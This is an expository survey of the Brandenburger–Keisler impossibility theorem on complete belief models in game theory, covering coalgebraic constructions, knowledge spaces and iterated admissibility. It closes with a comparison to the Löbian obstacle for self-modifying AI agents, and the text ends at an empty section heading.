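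In a game, D cannot be false everywhere if the language mentions strategies and Ann has at least two. Completeness gives her a type that assumes "Bob believes that Ann shows heads". Every type occurs with every strategy, so in some state she has this type and shows tails. None of the states she sees from that state sees it back, so D is true there. So for games, the answer to the corresponding problem is no if the language contains D. If the language does not contain D and there are finitely many strategies, the answer is yes, because the belief statements all have positive translations.

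### Models with exactly one type for each assumption

In the topological model, several types of Ann may assume the same set. Abramsky and Zvesper look for models without such duplicates. Write Sₐ and S_b for the sets of strategies and Tₐ and T_b for the sets of types, and let **P** be an operation that collects the sets that a player is allowed to assume. They want types that satisfy

Tₐ ≅ **P**(S_b × T_b) and T_b ≅ **P**(Sₐ × Tₐ),

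where ≅ means that the two sides match one to one and have the same structure. Each type of Ann then corresponds to exactly one permitted set of Bob's states. If **P** collected all subsets, Cantor's theorem would make this impossible.

Theoretical computer scientists solve equations of this kind with *final coalgebras*. Here, a coalgebra is a model in which each type comes with the set it sees. It is final if every such model maps into it in exactly one way that preserves what the types see. By Lambek's lemma, a final coalgebra satisfies the equations.

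The usual construction proceeds in stages. At first each player has one type, which carries no information. The next stage has a type for every permitted set of the opponent's strategies, the one after that has a type for every permitted set of pairs, each containing a strategy and an earlier type, and so on. The construction ends when a further stage adds nothing. If no finite stage ends it, we take the limit of the finite stages, called stage ω, and continue with ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Abramsky and Zvesper give three settings in which the construction ends.

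| Setting | Sets a player can assume | Where the construction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sets | Those with fewer than κ members, for a fixed infinite size κ | After stage ω; at ω + ω if the sets must be finite |
| Stone spaces | Compact sets | At stage ω |
| Algebraic lattices | Sets closed downward, or compact sets closed upward, in an ordering of the states | At stage ω |

In the first setting, Abramsky and Zvesper take κ to be an *inaccessible* size: a set with fewer than κ members also has fewer than κ subsets, and combining fewer than κ such sets never produces a set with κ members. Standard set theory cannot prove that uncountable inaccessible sizes exist, but the version with finite sets doesn't need them. If both players had fewer than κ states, each could assume every set of the other's states, which would contradict Cantor's theorem. So at least one player has κ states or more,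 and the other can't assume the set of all those states, which would rule out nothing. The model therefore lacks at least one of the first two entries on the theorem's list, "Ann is in some state or other" and "Bob is in some state or other".

Stone spaces are compact spaces that, like Cantor space, can be split into separate pieces at every scale. The model built on them is close to Brandenburger and Keisler's. In an algebraic lattice, one can think of the ordering as ranking states by how much information they contain. A player who considers a state possible must also consider every state below it possible, or every state above it in a second version of the lattice model. All three models allow "and", "or", the quantifiers, "believes" and "assumes", though in the lattices one sometimes has to enlarge a set to close it under the ordering.

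### Universal, complete and terminal models

Game theorists have three ways of saying that a model contains all possible beliefs, and they are not always equivalent. A model is *complete* if every set or probability that a type could have as its belief is the belief of some type. A *universal* model is built from hierarchies of beliefs, starting with beliefs about strategies or payoffs and adding beliefs about those beliefs until the process ends. A model is *terminal* if every other model maps into it in exactly one way that preserves beliefs. Many authors also call terminal models universal, because the best-known examples are both. Siniscalchi describes one for probabilistic beliefs that is also complete.

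Brandenburger and Keisler wrote in 2006 that they knew of no general account of how the three notions are related. Abramsky and Zvesper give part of one using category theory, the general theory of structures and the maps between them. In their account, a final coalgebra is a terminal model, and Lambek's lemma makes it complete. Arvanitis, Argyropoulos and Vassilakis (2025) list other category-theoretic treatments of the universal type space, from Vassilakis (1992) to Fukuda (2024).

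A complete model need not be terminal. Suppose that each player has one strategy and can assume only finite sets, including the empty set. We can build a model by giving each player one type that assumes the empty set, then repeatedly adding a type for each finite set of the other player's types that no type yet assumes. Each finite set of one player's types is then assumed by exactly one type of the other player, so the model is complete. But any chain of types in which each type's assumed set contains the next type must end at a type that assumes the empty set. If another model has one type for Ann and one for Bob, and each assumes the set containing the other, those two types form an endless chain. That model therefore cannot map into the complete one, so the complete one is not terminal.

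Martin Meier showed in 2008 that there is a universal model of both what players know and how probable they think things are. In *On the completeness of the universal knowledge–belief space* (2011), Pintér proved that this model is not complete, because some probability measures on it are not the beliefs of any type.

For sequential games, analysts also need to specify what players would believe after a surprising move. *Complete conditional type structures* (De Vito, 2023) gives conditions under which a complete model represents all hierarchies of such conditional beliefs, extending a 2010 result by Amanda Friedenberg. The shorter version, *Complete Conditional Type Structures (Extended Abstract)* (2023), distinguishes terminal models from weaker, finitely terminal ones. In that paper, a terminal model has, for every type in any other model, a type with the same entire hierarchy. A finitely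 terminal model only has to match each such type up to every finite level, possibly with a different type for each level.

Complete models may also have to give up convenient mathematical properties. In a lexicographic model, a player has a sequence of probability measures, and the later ones apply to events that the earlier ones give probability zero. According to *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (2023), no complete lexicographic model is both compact and continuous. Finite models have both properties but cannot be complete.

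### Why probability behaves better than knowledge

Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that a terminal model exists for probabilistic beliefs. They assumed that the basic facts the players are uncertain about form a compact space, and built the model from all the *coherent* hierarchies, those in which a player's beliefs at different levels agree with each other. Such a hierarchy assigns probabilities to events at every finite level. For it to count as a type, these probabilities must extend to a single probability measure over the basic facts and the opponent's whole hierarchy. Mertens and Zamir used compactness to obtain this measure.

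Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, showed that a terminal model exists even without any topology. They built it from the descriptions of every type in every possible model. A description consists of statements such as "player 1 gives probability at least 0.7 to the event that player 2 gives probability at least 0.5 to rain". All the descriptions draw on one fixed stock of statements, so they form a set. Each description belongs to a type in some model, and that type supplies the measure. Heifetz and Samet could not use all coherent hierarchies, because without topological assumptions some of them do not extend to a measure.

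This works because probabilities are continuous, meaning that if events grow step by step towards a limit, their probabilities approach the probability of the limit. A player's probabilities for all finite-level statements therefore determine the probabilities of every event built from those statements by repeated infinite combinations. Heifetz and Samet observe that their proof uses only this continuity and the fact that a larger event is never less probable, so it also covers some kinds of belief that do not obey the addition rule for probabilities.

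Knowledge lacks this kind of continuity. Suppose Ann knows that Bob has picked a whole number and considers every whole number possible. She does not know that his number is at most N for any particular N, but she knows the limit of these statements, which is that his number is at most some N. If Ann instead had probabilities and were certain that Bob had picked a whole number, her probability that it is at most N would have to approach 1 as N grows.

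Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank*, used this gap to show that no terminal model of knowledge exists if there are at least two players and two possible facts. In their models, a player at each state considers a set of states possible, always including the actual one, and knows whatever is true in all of them. The *rank* of a model is the stage at which statements about what the players know stop making new distinctions. A map that preserves knowledge cannot lead to a model of lower rank, so constructing models whose ranks have no upper limit is enough to rule out a terminal model.

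Their example has a coin and two players who are alternately sober and drunk. A player who is sober at stage 0 knows how the coin landed, and a player who is sober at stage n + 1 knows whether the other was sober at stage n. Each player also knows at which stages he himself was sober. From some finite stage on, both players must stay drunk until stage ω.

A player who is sober at stage ω knows whether the other gave up at an even or an odd stage. He could not have learned this at any finite stage, because after giving up himself he learns nothing more about the other, who may have held out until some later stage, even or odd. Stage ω therefore adds a new distinction, the stages after it add more, and the same construction works at every later limit. Heifetz and Samet (1999), in *Hierarchies of knowledge*, construct a standard model for each possible length of the descriptions, and there is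 no greatest length.

In 2005, Meier extended the impossibility to beliefs that are neither probabilistic nor necessarily true, such as those in belief models. Yet Siniscalchi reports that Mariotti, Meier and Piccione constructed a universal, complete and terminal model for such beliefs in the same year. This was possible because they made topological assumptions, as Brandenburger and Keisler did for their positive language. The two results therefore differ in which events the players can have beliefs about.

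Martin Meier (2006) shows the effect of that choice most directly, because he keeps the kind of belief fixed. He studied probabilities that must obey the addition rule only for finitely many events, so they need not be continuous. A player could be certain that the number is a whole number and still give probability zero to "at most N" for every N. Meier found that a terminal model exists if one limits the events in advance, for example by fixing a size κ and combining only fewer than κ events at a time. If every set of states counts as an event, no terminal model exists, as a version of the story about the drunk players shows.

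A topology does not always impose such a limit. Pintér (2009) showed that there is no terminal model among topological type spaces in general. Compactness helps because it restricts what a player can rule out. If a compact space contains the whole numbers, they must approach some further point, ∞. Ann can then assume only compact sets, so if she considers every whole number possible, she must also consider ∞ possible. She therefore no longer knows that the number is finite, and she learns nothing new by going from all the finite bounds to their limit.

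## What the theorem means for the analysis of games

Analysts make belief models and formal languages to describe games. If an analyst can build a belief model and reason about it in first-order logic, it seems arbitrary to deny the players the same ability. The players' language then contains every statement on the theorem's list, and the model lacks at least one of the beliefs on that list. So the players can think about some statements that they cannot assume. Brandenburger and Keisler call this "a kind of basic limitation in the analysis of games".

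The severity of the limitation depends on whether players need the analyst's language and whether a model must let them assume everything they can express in it.

### Must the players share the analyst's language?

Some statements on the list describe the analyst's model more than anything a player is likely to think. "Bob rules out nothing" means Bob considers every state of Ann in the model possible. Ann can think Bob is open-minded without thinking of all those states, and the statement's meaning changes whenever the analyst adds a state. One could therefore reply that players need words for strategies and beliefs, but not for "every state in the model".

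This reply is less convincing for the diagonal statement D. Suppose Ann is bluffing and is sure that her bluff has made Bob rule out what she is actually planning. Then in every state of Bob that she considers possible, he rules out her actual state, so D is true. Card players have such thoughts about each other without any training in logic. An analyst who keeps D out of the language can have a complete model, such as the topological one. But in that model Bob can never have "Ann is sure that I am wrong about her" as his strongest belief, though a suspicious opponent might well have it.

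### Should a model contain every belief?

An incomplete model may describe its players correctly. In *Admissibility in Games*, Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) treat such a model as a description of the context in which people play. The players' earlier experience may have ruled out some beliefs about each other, as it has for two drivers in a country where everyone keeps to the right. A complete model is the special case in which no beliefs have been ruled out. On this view, the theorem is a problem for analysts who want a model without any context, but not for those who know which beliefs to leave out.

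The demand that players be able to *assume* everything is also strong, since a player who assumes a statement has no further opinion about the opponent. But requiring only that they be able to believe everything is too weak. Suppose Ann can either take $2 or guess which side of a coin Bob will show, winning $3 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. Taking the $2 is best if she gives each side a probability of at least 1/3. But in the weakly complete model, where each of Ann's types is certain of a single state of Bob, taking the $2 is never rational.

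A useful model therefore needs types that leave possibilities open. This is a weaker requirement than having every definable statement assumed exactly. Something like exactness matters when players are cautious, because a cautious player has to take account of everything the opponent might rationally do.

### How a missing belief changes the justified strategies

Epistemic game theorists study what players must believe to choose the strategies a given *solution concept* predicts. A solution concept is a rule for selecting strategies, such as repeatedly deleting bad ones. Friedenberg and Keisler (2020), in *Iterated Dominance Revisited*, use the following game to show why the result depends on which beliefs the model includes. Ann chooses a row and Bob a column, and each cell gives Ann's payoff first.

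| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| M | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

One strategy *strongly dominates* another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. For Bob, L strongly dominates R. Once we delete R, U strongly dominates D for Ann. After we delete D, no remaining strategy is strongly dominated, so U, M, L and C survive.

We need a model with Harsanyi's types and probabilities, called a *type structure*, to say which strategies the players' reasoning can justify. Suppose that Ann has one type, which is certain that Bob plays L, and Bob has one type, which is certain that Ann plays U. Then U is Ann's only rational choice and L is Bob's. Each player believes that the other is rational, believes that the other believes this, and so on. Game theorists call this rationality and common belief in rationality. M survives deletion but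 is not justified here, because no type of Ann expects C.

Adding a type of Ann that expects C would not be enough. If no type of Bob expects M, C is never rational for him, so a type of Ann that expects C does not believe that he is rational. Ann must expect C because she thinks that Bob expects M, and he must expect M because he thinks that she expects C. Friedenberg and Keisler's second structure, which has three types for Ann and two for Bob, includes types with these beliefs, so it justifies all four surviving strategies. It also has a type of Ann that expects R. D is rational for this type but remains unjustified, because the type does not believe that Bob is rational.

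Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel proved in 1987 that justified strategies survive deletion, and that for every game some structure justifies all the survivors. An analyst who does not know what the players believe could therefore combine the predictions of all structures and would never need a complete one. Friedenberg and Keisler want to justify the survivors from the players' point of view, which requires a single structure rich enough to do so. They reject choosing the types to suit the surviving strategies, because the analyst would then be using the solution concept to justify itself. Completeness, in the sense that every possible belief belongs to some type, does not refer to the solution concept.

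### Caution and iterated admissibility

Combining the predictions of all structures no longer works when the players are cautious. One strategy *weakly dominates* another if it never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. A strategy is *admissible* if no other strategy, pure or mixed, weakly dominates it. *Iterated admissibility* repeatedly deletes every inadmissible strategy. The payoffs below are illustrative and follow the pattern of an example in Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler's paper. If Ann plays U, she stays out and each player gets 2, whatever Bob does.

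| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| M | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

U always gives Ann more than M, so we eliminate M first. R then gives Bob as much as L if Ann plays U and more if she plays D, so we eliminate L. Ann now gets 3 from D and only 2 from U, so we eliminate U, which leaves D and R.

Larry Samuelson pointed out in 1992 that caution and belief in rationality seem to conflict. A strategy is admissible exactly when it is best under some belief that gives positive probability to everything the opponent can do. So if Bob is cautious, he gives Ann's strategy M positive probability. But if he also thinks that Ann is rational, he should give M zero probability, since it is never rational for her.

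Brandenburger and colleagues resolve the conflict with lexicographic beliefs, which are ordered lists of probability measures. A player uses each later measure only to break ties left by the earlier ones. If Bob's first measure gives probability 1 to U, his second to D and his third to M, then he considers all three possible, but D infinitely less likely than U and M infinitely less likely than D. A player is *rational* in this setting if their list rules nothing out and their strategy is best under it.

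Now suppose that each player has a single type. Ann's first hypothesis is L and her second is R, so she plays U. Bob's hypotheses are U, then M, then D. The first leaves him indifferent and the second favours L, so he plays L. U is the only rational choice for Ann in this structure, and Bob considers it infinitely more likely than her other choices. He may rank M above D because both would be irrational for her. Ann is therefore justified in staying out by playing U, although iterated admissibility deletes it.

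If we add a type of Ann that expects R, D is rational for that type. A Bob who thinks that Ann is rational must now take D more seriously than M, so he plays R. An Ann who expects this plays D. The absence of Ann's expectation of R had changed how Bob could interpret her not staying out. Combining the predictions of both structures would still include U and L, so only a sufficiently rich structure gives the iteratively admissible strategies.

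### What "assumes" means in the 2008 paper

Brandenburger and colleagues say that Ann *assumes* an event E, such as "Bob is rational", if she considers E infinitely more likely than its negation. For a list of measures μ₀, …, μₙ₋₁ that rules nothing out, this holds if there is a cut-off j such that:

- μᵢ(E) = 1 for every i up to j;
- μᵢ(E) = 0 for every i after j;
- every open set that overlaps E has an overlap with positive probability under some measure on the list.

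With finitely many states, the last condition follows from the others. In an infinite structure, it prevents Ann from being sure that Bob is rational while neglecting some of the ways he could be rational. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Supplement to "Admissibility in Games"*, give an example in which Bob can rationally play L with any of his infinitely many types, but C with only one. Ann meets the first two conditions for "Bob is rational", but she gives that one case probability zero under every measure, so she never considers that he might rationally play C.

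An analyst who used only those two conditions would predict that Bob plays L or C and that Ann might play D. But if Ann "steps into the analyst's shoes", in the supplement's phrase, and takes this prediction seriously, she must consider C more likely than R, and D is no longer rational for her. The third condition removes this inconsistency. The idea that players can use the analyst's tools therefore helps to decide what "assume" should mean here, whereas in the 2006 paper it leads to an impossibility.

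With lexicographic beliefs, as in a belief model, a player can assume an event without assuming a weaker one. Suppose Ann's first measure gives probability 1 to state 1, and her second gives probability ½ each to states 2 and 3. She assumes {1} and {1, 2, 3}, but not {1, 2}, because her second measure gives it probability ½. Otherwise the two notions of assuming differ considerably. A player who rules out nothing can assume several events, one inside another, if her beliefs are lexicographic, but in a belief model she can assume only that the opponent is in some state or other.

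### What completeness achieves

With these definitions, Brandenburger and colleagues prove a positive result about players who reason to a finite depth. At stage one, each player is rational. At each later stage, each player also assumes that the other meets the previous stage's conditions. In a complete structure, the strategies players can choose at stage m are exactly those that survive m rounds of deleting inadmissible strategies (Theorem 9.1). In their paper, a structure is complete if every lexicographic belief that rules nothing out belongs to some type, and at least one type's belief does rule something out. Such structures exist for every finite game.

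Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi had used completeness in a similar way in 2002. They studied games in which players move in turn, and a solution concept called *extensive-form rationalizability*. A player *strongly believes* an event if she is certain of it as long as it is consistent with what she has seen. If she strongly believes that her opponent is rational, she therefore tries to explain even a surprising move as a rational one.

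The game with the two stacks of coins shows how this works. Passing twice is never rational for Ann. If she thinks Bob might pass, she does better by taking the $4 on her second turn, and if she is sure he will not, she does better by taking the $2 at once. Passing once can be rational if she expects him to pass. So if Ann passes and Bob strongly believes that she is rational, he concludes that she will take the $4, and takes it first. Ann foresees this and takes the $2 at once. Backward induction, which means working backwards from the end of the game, gives the same outcome. Both extensive-form rationalizability and iterated admissibility lead to the backward-induction outcome in games where players see all earlier moves, provided there are no ties among certain payoffs.

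Bob's inference depends on the model containing a type of Ann that expects him to pass. Without that type, the model contains no rational explanation for her passing. Bob could then respond to a pass by expecting her to pass again, and his own plan to pass would count as justified.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi's structures and those of the 2008 paper do not contradict the 2006 theorem because, as Brandenburger and Keisler explain, their topological assumptions effectively restrict the language in which the players frame beliefs.

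### Why players cannot assume rationality all the way

Brandenburger and colleagues call the full, infinite list of conditions *rationality and common assumption of rationality*: Ann is rational, assumes that Bob is rational, assumes that he is rational and assumes that she is rational, and so on, and likewise for Bob. Theorem 10.1 shows that no state satisfies this list if the structure is complete and *continuous* (roughly, nearby types have nearby beliefs) and at least one player's payoffs depend on that player's own choice. The list therefore cannot justify iterated admissibility in every game at once in such a structure, although one would expect it to.

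The obstacle is that Ann's list of hypotheses is finite. Let E₁ be the event that Bob is rational, E₂ the event that he also assumes that Ann is rational, and so on. Each event contains the next. To assume a smaller event, Ann generally needs an earlier cut-off in her list, because the smaller event excludes states that the larger one allows. Two events can share a cut-off only if they have the same closure, meaning that they become the same set once we add their limit points. In a complete and continuous structure, the closures shrink at every stage, so each event needs an earlier cut-off than the one before. The cut-off eventually reaches Ann's first hypothesis, and she cannot assume the next event. Brandenburger and colleagues suspect that infinite lists would not help as long as every list has a first hypothesis.

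This is a different theorem from the 2006 one, although both papers are about completeness and assuming.

| | 2006 theorem | 2008 negative result |
|---|---|---|
| A player's belief | A set of possible states | A finite, ordered list of probability measures |
| "Ann assumes E" | The states she considers possible are exactly those in E | She considers E infinitely more likely than its negation |
| What is impossible | A model complete for its own first-order language | A state with common assumption of rationality in a complete, continuous structure |
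| Source of the difficulty | A statement that compares a state with itself | A finite list and an endless series of shrinking events |

The 2006 theorem shows that certain languages have no complete models. The 2008 result concerns complete structures that do exist, and shows that one infinitely long condition never holds in them. The 2008 result also depends on payoffs and topology, which the 2006 proof does not use.

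Battigalli and Siniscalchi avoid the difficulty because their players need to be ready only for what they might learn during the game. The supplement explains the contrast in terms of such evidence. Suppose Ann is considering an unknown number from 0 to 1 and strongly believes, for every positive integer m, that it is at most 1/m. If she learns that the number is at least 0.01, she can still be certain that it is at most 1/100, and she gives up the stronger claims. If she learns only that it is positive, the evidence is consistent with each claim separately, so she must remain certain of all of them, even though no positive number satisfies them all.

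Evidence of the form "at least 0.01" corresponds to a closed set, as does what a player learns in a game tree. Evidence of the form "positive" corresponds to a set that is open but not closed. A player who is cautious in the sense of the 2008 paper must be ready for every open set, including sets like this one.

The negative result matters little for any one finite game. Deletion ends after finitely many rounds, so assuming rationality up to that depth is enough. But the depth varies from game to game, and the analyst has to know it before stating the condition.

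### Keisler and Lee's reply

The 2008 paper left open whether a discontinuous structure could avoid the impossibility. Keisler and Lee (2023), in *Common Assumption of Rationality*, prove that one can. For every finite two-player game in which at least one player has a choice, there is a complete structure with a state at which rationality and common assumption of rationality hold. They also show that in any complete structure with such a state, the strategies consistent with these conditions are exactly the iteratively admissible ones.

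The proof of the second result uses the finite list again. There are only finitely many cut-offs, so if Ann assumes infinitely many shrinking events, she must assume infinitely many of them at the same cut-off. Those events have the same closure, so from some stage on, any state the events lose has remaining states arbitrarily close to it. Because there are only finitely many strategies, such a loss never removes a strategy altogether.

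Keisler and Lee showed that every complete structure in which common assumption of rationality is possible has a continuous counterpart, also complete, with the same hierarchies of beliefs. This cast doubt on a reading some had given the 2008 result, that continuous complete structures contain too many hierarchies. The two structures differ in their topology, which determines which types count as close to each other. The third condition for assuming an event refers to open sets, so a change of topology changes how much Ann must consider possible before she can assume the event. Keisler and Lee describe this as a difference in the degree of caution. Ordinary common belief in rationality is not sensitive to topology in this way, provided that the same events have probabilities.

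Keisler and Lee's reply shows that the infinite line of reasoning is coherent. But if two structures contain the same hierarchies and only one allows common assumption of rationality, then whether that condition can hold depends on more than what the players believe about each other. It is hard to say what closeness between types represents in the players' thinking. Keisler and Lee's structure also depends on the payoffs of the game, and they leave open whether one structure would work for all games with the same strategies.

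Other researchers have changed the condition and kept continuity. Emiliano Catonini and Nicodemo De Vito replace "assumes" with a notion they call cautious belief. In the universal structure of lexicographic beliefs, which is complete and continuous, their conditions justify exactly the iteratively admissible strategies. An earlier approach, published by Christian Ewerhart in 2002, differs more from the original. His players assign probability zero to an opponent's strategy unless they can prove that the opponent might play it. If they reason in a system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, they choose iteratively admissible strategies. This result apparently does not depend on completeness.

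### What complete structures do not guarantee

Friedenberg and Keisler show that even when players are not assumed to be cautious, a complete structure with ordinary probabilities may have no state that satisfies rationality and common belief in rationality. They construct such a structure for every game in which no player has a strategy that is always at least as good as all of that player's others. Any finite number of levels of belief in rationality is possible there and justifies the right strategies, but no state satisfies all the levels at once. Game theorists had often said that in a complete structure with ordinary probabilities, rationality and common belief in rationality justify exactly the strategies that survive deletion of strongly dominated ones, but this is false without topological conditions.

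In their construction, each type is an infinite sequence of whole numbers. The first number records which strategies are best for the type. If those strategies survive deletion, the second number limits the order to which the type believes in rationality. For example, a type of Ann whose second number is 5 believes in rationality up to the fourth order but not the fifth. Since the number is finite, every type fails to believe in rationality at some order.

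The structure is nevertheless complete. For Ann's belief to have no limit, she would have to be certain that Bob's limit exceeds 1, exceeds 2, and so on. All of Bob's limits are finite, so no probability measure over his types can assign probability 1 to every one of these statements. Completeness requires a type only for each measure that exists, and every such measure has a limit.

The game with the rows U, M and D shows that a structure can contain every belief about its own types and still lack one of the simplest hierarchies of beliefs. In the structure with one type for each player, Ann is sure that Bob plays L, sure that he is sure that she plays U, and so on forever. This hierarchy satisfies rationality and common belief in rationality, so the complete structure cannot contain it. But for any finite n, the complete structure has a type of Ann whose beliefs match the first n levels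 of this hierarchy.

The type spaces in Friedenberg and Keisler's example are not compact, but the belief maps, which assign each type its belief, are continuous. Friedenberg and Keisler also relabel the types to obtain an example with compact type spaces and discontinuous belief maps. Friedenberg had proved in 2010 that a complete structure with compact type spaces and continuous belief maps contains all hierarchies. To justify the surviving strategies, it is enough for the structure to contain every hierarchy that occurs in some structure with finitely many types (Theorem 8.1).

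Dropping either compactness or continuity can remove beliefs that matter for the analysis, so these conditions do more than simplify the mathematics. This makes them harder to interpret. Requiring every belief about types to be present is directly a condition on the players, whereas requiring the set of types to be compact constrains them only through its consequences for which hierarchies exist.

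Without topological conditions, even two levels of belief can be a problem. Every complete structure contains all finite-order beliefs that occur in structures with countably many types. But Friedenberg and Keisler prove that standard set theory, if consistent, is not enough to prove that every complete, continuous structure contains all second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what the other player believes about the basic facts. For example, Bob might think that Ann is equally likely to give rain any probability between 0 and 1, which spreads his belief evenly over uncountably many possibilities.

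Suppose every set of types in a structure, however irregular, counts as an event. Unless ordinary length can be extended to a probability for all sets of numbers between 0 and 1, each probability measure in the structure is concentrated on countably many types. The structure can then be complete without containing Bob's belief. Set theory cannot prove that length has such an extension, so it cannot exclude this case. The topological assumptions that game theorists usually make about type spaces do exclude it.

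### The open question about a logic

Instead of relying on topology, an analyst could restrict what the players can say. Brandenburger and Keisler ask whether there is a logic L that meets three requirements:

1. For every game, there is a belief model that is complete for L.
2. L can express rationality, belief in rationality, and similar notions.
3. Together, these yield familiar solution concepts, such as the ones for which completeness has been important.

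For finite games and strong dominance, their positive language comes close to an answer. Ann's strategy counts as rational if no other strategy, pure or mixed, weakly dominates it against the strategies of Bob that she considers possible. To express this, the analyst lists the finitely many cases that satisfy it. Each case is a positive statement of the form "Ann plays s, believes that Bob plays one of the strategies in a set S, and considers each strategy in S possible". "Bob believes that Ann is rational" is then also positive, and so is every further level.

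In the topological model, these conditions justify a strategy exactly when it survives the deletion of strongly dominated strategies. If Ann's strategy s survives, it is best under some probability on Bob's surviving strategies, so it is admissible against the strategies to which that probability gives positive weight. Because the model is complete, it contains a type of Ann that considers exactly those strategies possible and believes that Bob meets the conditions of the previous level. The conditions define compact sets that shrink from level to level, so some state satisfies all of them at once.

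The same approach does not yield iterated admissibility. In the game where Ann can stay out, strong dominance removes only M, and Bob may still play L. L is ruled out only if Bob considers M possible but infinitely less likely than D, and a belief model cannot represent such comparisons. A logic for iterated admissibility would have to describe degrees of plausibility and have complete models for every game. Keisler and Lee's structures provide the degrees of plausibility, but only for one game at a time and without a language for expressing the players' assumptions.

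## The Löbian obstacle compared

Agent foundations, the theoretical study of ideal reasoners and the worlds that contain them, also has an impossibility result about one reasoner's view of another. Suppose an artificial agent can rewrite its program or build a successor, and tries to verify beforehand that the new version will act well. If the agent accepts only what it can prove, and the new version uses the same system of proof, a 1955 theorem of Martin Löb prevents the agent from showing that the new version's proofs are reliable. Researchers call this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*. Like the Brandenburger–Keisler theorem, it comes from a diagonal argument, so one may ask whether the two limits are the same.

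### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory that contains arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory). Gödel's method gives every sentence and proof a number, so we can write "T proves P" as a statement about whole numbers. In this section, □P stands for that statement, so □ now means "provable" where it earlier meant "believed".

To establish that its own proofs of P are reliable, T would have to prove □P → P, "if P is provable in T, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it already proves P.

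The proof uses three facts about provability:

- **Necessitation.** If T proves P, then T proves □P. A proof is a finite list of formulas, and T knows enough arithmetic to check it line by line.
- **Distribution.** T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). A proof of "if P then Q" and a proof of P can always be joined into a proof of Q, and T can verify this.
- **Internal necessitation.** T proves □P → □□P. This is the first fact again, established this time by T itself.

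The proof of Löb's theorem also uses a self-referential sentence. For any sentence P, Gödel's method yields a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → P). In words, ψ is "if this sentence is provable, then P".

Now suppose that T proves □P → P.

1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → P), by the choice of ψ.
2. T proves □(ψ → (□ψ → P)), by necessitation.
3. T proves □ψ → □(□ψ → P), by distribution.
4. T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □P), by distribution again.
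5. T proves □ψ → □□ψ, by internal necessitation.
6. T proves □ψ → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. T proves □ψ → P, from line 6 and the supposition.
8. T proves ψ, because ψ is equivalent to line 7.
9. T proves □ψ, by necessitation.
10. T proves P, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines show, without using the supposition, that a proof of ψ would give a proof of P. The supposition then lets us infer P from "P is provable", which is enough to prove ψ and therefore P.

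If P is the sentence 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T does not prove a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. So a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why an agent cannot approve its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. They study agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the design repeats from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor.

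Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a simple version. Their agent has a fallback action, which may be to do nothing, and a *suggester*, a clever component that the agent does not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action and a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback. The agent checks the proof, takes the action if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the fallback. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback.

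Suppose the suggester proposes installing a successor of the same design, whose proofs are in a theory T′ and whose fallback is provably at least as good as the agent's own. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will either take its fallback or take an action that T′ proves to be at least as good. To approve the successor, the agent must infer from "T′ proves that the action is at least as good" that the action is at least as good. The agent does not know which action the successor will take, so T must prove this implication for every possible action.

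If T′ is T, Löb's theorem applies to each of these statements. T would then prove that no action is worse than the successor's fallback. A sound theory will not prove this if it is false, so the agent cannot justify the rewrite by this argument, even if the successor is safe.

The agent would not need such general trust if it could predict everything the successor will do, but then it would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *Vingean principle* in *Vingean Reflection* (abstract in MIRI's *New report*, 2015). They think real agents are unlikely to act entirely on proofs, but they consider proof the best formal model available for reasoning about a successor in general terms.

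The post *a simple model of the loebstacle* uses a game to show what the agent loses. A line of agents take turns, and each can continue, quit or explode. Quitting ends the game with no further payoff, and exploding has a payoff of −10. If agent n continues, it earns 2⁻ⁿ plus whatever its successors earn. If every agent continues, agent 1 earns ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

If these agents use Fallenstein and Soares's design, with quitting as the fallback, agent 1 knows that agent 2 will explode only if it has a proof that exploding is at least as good as quitting. Such a proof exists only if T is inconsistent, but T cannot prove its own consistency. So unless agent 1 can predict what agent 2's suggester will propose, it cannot rule out an explosion, and it quits and gets 0.

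### A weaker theory for each generation

An agent can trust a successor that uses a different theory. Fallenstein and Soares describe the simplest arrangement, which they take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axioms "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ". An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. The seventh successor uses T₀, and the argument doesn't justify an eighth.

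Starting higher only postpones the end, because every descending path through the hierarchy is finite, even if we continue it past all the finite stages. We could also weaken the successor by giving it only some of the axioms. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. But a successor with finitely many axioms is weaker than ZFC, and it faces the same problem with its own successor.

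The obstacle also affects the *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares point out that if the machine doesn't rewrite itself, it remains a Gödel machine. If its theory were inconsistent, it could accept any proposal, and might by luck accept the best one. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better than leaving itself unchanged.

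### The danger of too much trust

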